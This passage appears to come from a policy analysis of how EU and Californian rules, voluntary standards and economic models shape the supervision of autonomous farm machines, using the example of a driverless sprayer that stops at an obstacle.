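The Data Act gives farmers another way to find out what a machine recorded. Since 12 September 2025, people and businesses that own, rent or lease a connected product have had a right to the data it generates, free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, in real time. They can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent mechanic. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can easily access the data.

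This right helps address the concerns about control of farm data that dairy farmers and fruit growers raised in surveys, but it helps an operator much less during a fault. It covers raw data and data the company has processed enough to make usable, but generally not conclusions the company has drawn from the data. A farmer might obtain the distance readings from the moment the sprayer stopped, but not the software's classification of the object as a person. The format must also be machine-readable, which does not ensure that a farmer can read the data on a phone.

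The right belongs to the farm that owns or leases the machine, so an employee who refuels the machine cannot invoke the right. Companies can also restrict access to the data, within limits, to protect trade secrets or the machine's security. For a low-skill operator, the right is probably most useful for letting an adviser or mechanic receive the data and explain it.

### Voluntary standards and codes

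When California regulators considered driverless tractors in 2022, staff of the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board found that industry standards specifically addressed them but US federal rules did not. The main international standard is ISO 18497. Its 2018 edition covered highly automated farm machines, and a four-part 2024 revision extends to partly automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. The parts cover design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones, and how to verify that a machine meets the requirements.

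ISO 18497 is voluntary, but a manufacturer may have good reason to follow it. Under EU law, a machine that meets an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A buyer can also require compliance with a standard in a contract.

The British and Australian codes deal more with how farms use the machines. Australian grain growers, machinery companies and precision farming specialists produced their code in 2021, and the British Standards Institution published BS 8646, which covers autonomous machinery in agriculture and horticulture, in 2023. Both are guidance, so breaking them is not an offence in itself, but farms must still follow general workplace safety law. Guidance can allow for differences between farms that a single rule would miss. For example, a robot in a fenced field at night needs different supervision from one working beside fruit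 pickers. But this approach leaves more to the farmer, who has to assess the risks of a machine that somebody else designed.

### Five levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals most directly with what an operator can find out. It separates people who may have no technical expertise, such as end users and bystanders, from the experts who certify systems, investigate accidents or give evidence in court. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5. An accident investigator may need a detailed log that would be useless to an operator using a phone in the field.

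The levels for users can be paraphrased and applied to a sprayer that has stopped:

| Level | What the user gets | On the stopped sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General information, such as a manual | A page or video on why the sprayer stops |
| 2 | Interactive training | A practice stop and restart in a simulator |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | "Stopped: object on the path, 6 metres ahead" |
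| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | "If the object moves away, I will wait for you" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | A marked picture for a beginner, sensor readings for a mechanic |

A manufacturer can use the scale to set a target, and a buyer can use it to compare products. It is more precise than a legal duty to be "easily understood", because an inspector can check whether a sprayer shows why it stopped.

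A higher level is not necessarily better for a low-skill operator, though. Constant explanation could distract someone driving another machine, and a picture that appears with the alert may be more useful than an answer the operator has to know how to ask for. The scale also rates what the system offers, not whether the operator can understand it, so a level 3 sprayer could answer every question promptly in English even if its operator reads only Romanian.

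### A sprayer stops at an obstacle

If a self-propelled sprayer sold in the EU in March 2027 stops for an obstacle while its operator is in the farm office, the Machinery Regulation determines some of what happens next, and the manufacturer decides the rest.

| Step | What the regulation requires | What the manufacturer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Devices that detect people, domestic animals and other hazardous obstacles, or a protected enclosure, or both | Which sensors to use |
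| Stop | The machine carries out its safety functions by itself | How to stop the machine safely |
| Report | An alert, if the operator needs to intervene, and an accurate view of the situation | Whether to mark the obstacle in a picture |
| Restart | A remote start only while the operator can see the working area and the protective devices work | How the operator confirms that the path is clear |
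| Record | Data on certain safety decisions, kept for a year for the authorities | Whether the farmer sees the data too |

The operator may stop the sprayer, start it or move it to a safe position. On a plain reading, the operator is not allowed to use the supervisory function to draw a new route around an obstacle or change the dose. That conflicts with Edet's list of what an operator should be able to do, which includes changing the machine's plans. The restriction makes sense for a beginner who might steer into a ditch, but it could mean that an experienced farmer has to walk across a field to get the sprayer past a fallen branch.

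The machine must keep performing the safety functions that protect people, even when a remote supervisor orders it to start. A button that makes the sprayer ignore what its sensors have detected, even for a minute, would therefore need careful justification.

The regulation also allows a sprayer in automatic mode to restart without the operator if this creates no hazard, so a sprayer that stopped for a deer could carry on once the deer had left. The operator would then need a message that the problem was over. Without one, they might set out across the field towards a machine that had started moving again.

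Somebody standing near the sprayer may get no warning before it moves. The general rules require a sound or light signal before a machine starts if nothing else ensures that people are out of the danger zone. For mobile machinery, though, the regulation requires this signal only before reversing. The control system or the operator must still make sure that nobody is in danger.

Nobody has to test whether a non-expert understands the alert. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the safety requirements, obliges manufacturers to test how evenly and accurately a sprayer applies pesticide, but it sets no comparable test or pass mark for whether people understand the screen. An outside body has to assess safety systems whose machine learning continues to evolve, but this assessment doesn't cover the operator's understanding. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't require a test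 with users either, so copying them into the Machinery Regulation would not add one.

A manufacturer still has some reason to run such a test. It has to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and ensure that foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. It is very predictable that an operator will press "start" without looking at the picture after fifty false alarms. If an accident followed, a company that had never watched a beginner use the screen would find it harder to argue that it had considered this.

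### California's operator rule

In California, the same sprayer could not work near employees without somebody at the controls. A workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the operator may be away from the normal driving position if they can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, can stop the machine, and stay within 10 feet of the controls. The speed limit is then 2 miles an hour. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gives speeds of 8 to 12 miles an hour for commercial autonomous models.

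The Californian rule specifies where the operator has to be but not what a screen should show. The EU regulation sets requirements for the information and controls, and lets the operator be off site. It does not stop member states from adding their own rules to protect workers who use machinery, so a country could require somebody on site.

California may allow driverless machines in an empty field, but this is not certain. Agri-Pulse reports that a memo from the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, allows them if no workers are in the danger zone. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, also understands that an empty field is not a place of employment, but The Mendocino Voice found that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this.

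The state has moved slowly towards a new rule. In November 2024 the standards board ordered an advisory committee, which met three times, for the last time in August 2025. The agenda in the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) includes a session on machines that apply pesticides. Staff then drafted options but did not publish them. At the end of August 2026 the old rule was still in force and formal rulemaking had not begun.

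Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, describes a deadlock in which labour unions wanted data from Californian farms, but the rule prevents farms from running the machines that would produce it. The board had been following Monarch's trial, but in November 2025 the company gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers. A supervised trial could still record near misses and how people respond to alerts, but it would provide little evidence of what happens when nobody is there.

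### What constant supervision costs

The economic case against keeping a person beside every machine is clearest for small tractors. In *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021) modelled English grain farms using costs and experience from Hands Free Hectare, a project that converted ordinary farm machines to drive themselves. They assumed that an autonomous machine works up to 22 hours a day, except at harvest, and needs human supervision for 10% of its time in the field.

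| Arable land | Small autonomous tractors | Small tractors with drivers | Medium tractor with driver | Large tractor with driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hectares | £140 | £168 | £212 | £288 |
| 143 hectares | £125 | £150 | £157 | £182 |
| 256 hectares | £122 | £140 | £136 | £152 |
| 450 hectares | £118 | £137 | £140 | £131 |

The figures are the cost of producing a tonne of wheat, including the farmer's own labour. Wheat costs least to produce with autonomous tractors at every farm size, and the saving over the larger tractors is greatest on the smallest farm.

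The 10% supervision assumption greatly affects the labour cost. A tractor that works for 22 hours needs 2.2 hours of supervision, which costs about £21 at the model's wage of £9.75 an hour. Constant supervision would cost about £215. The farm would then pay for as many hours of labour as it would with a driver, and would also pay £23,262 more for equipment (£91,162 instead of £67,900). Maritan and colleagues' comparison of robots with conventional machines is consistent with this.

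The calculation assumes one person per machine. If one person can watch three, the labour cost per machine falls by two thirds. Some farms would also save pesticide and fertiliser, even with a person in the field. The German machinery experts whom Rübcke von Veltheim and colleagues interviewed saw more potential in these savings than in saving wages. Even so, the researchers conclude that the market share of field robots will depend above all on legislation.

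### What a person on site can prevent

The safety argument is about failures that the machine may not handle by itself. Agri-Pulse reports that board members and labour groups at a hearing in California said a tractor could lose its connection and crush a worker, hackers could take control, or a sensor could break. In all three cases, somebody nearby with a working stop button could help, while an operator in an office might see only a frozen screen. A person on site can also notice things that no sensor measures, such as children playing at the edge of the field.

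Another question at the same hearing was what happens when the operator needs a bathroom break. Breaks and boredom both weaken human supervision. California's rule requires people to do the long, uneventful monitoring that manufacturers must avoid under the EU regulation.

Keeping people away from machines can prevent injuries too. Cal-OSHA Reporter argues that having fewer workers in the field means fewer cases of heat illness and fewer injuries from the work itself. Godwin mentions rollovers that injure people riding on conventional equipment. These benefits go mainly to the person who no longer drives. A picker still working in the next row gains nothing from them and takes on the risk of encountering the robot. That is a good reason to include pickers in trials, which Monarch did not do. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," the board's chair, David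 Thomas, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*.

Much of the dispute comes from treating being nearby and watching constantly as the same thing. Most of the extra cost comes from paying somebody only to watch one machine, while much of the safety benefit comes from having somebody close enough to stop it and check what is wrong. A rule could require a person within reach whenever others are in the field, allow that person to do other work or look after several machines, and set looser requirements for a light robot than for a full-size tractor.

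A vineyard near Hopland, California, already works roughly this way. Six robots, each weighing about 900 pounds, treat the vines with ultraviolet light at night. Nobody rides on them, but a person in the field controls the equipment, according to The Mendocino Voice. If one person can supervise all six, supervision takes about 17% of the machines' working time, not far above the 10% in the English model.
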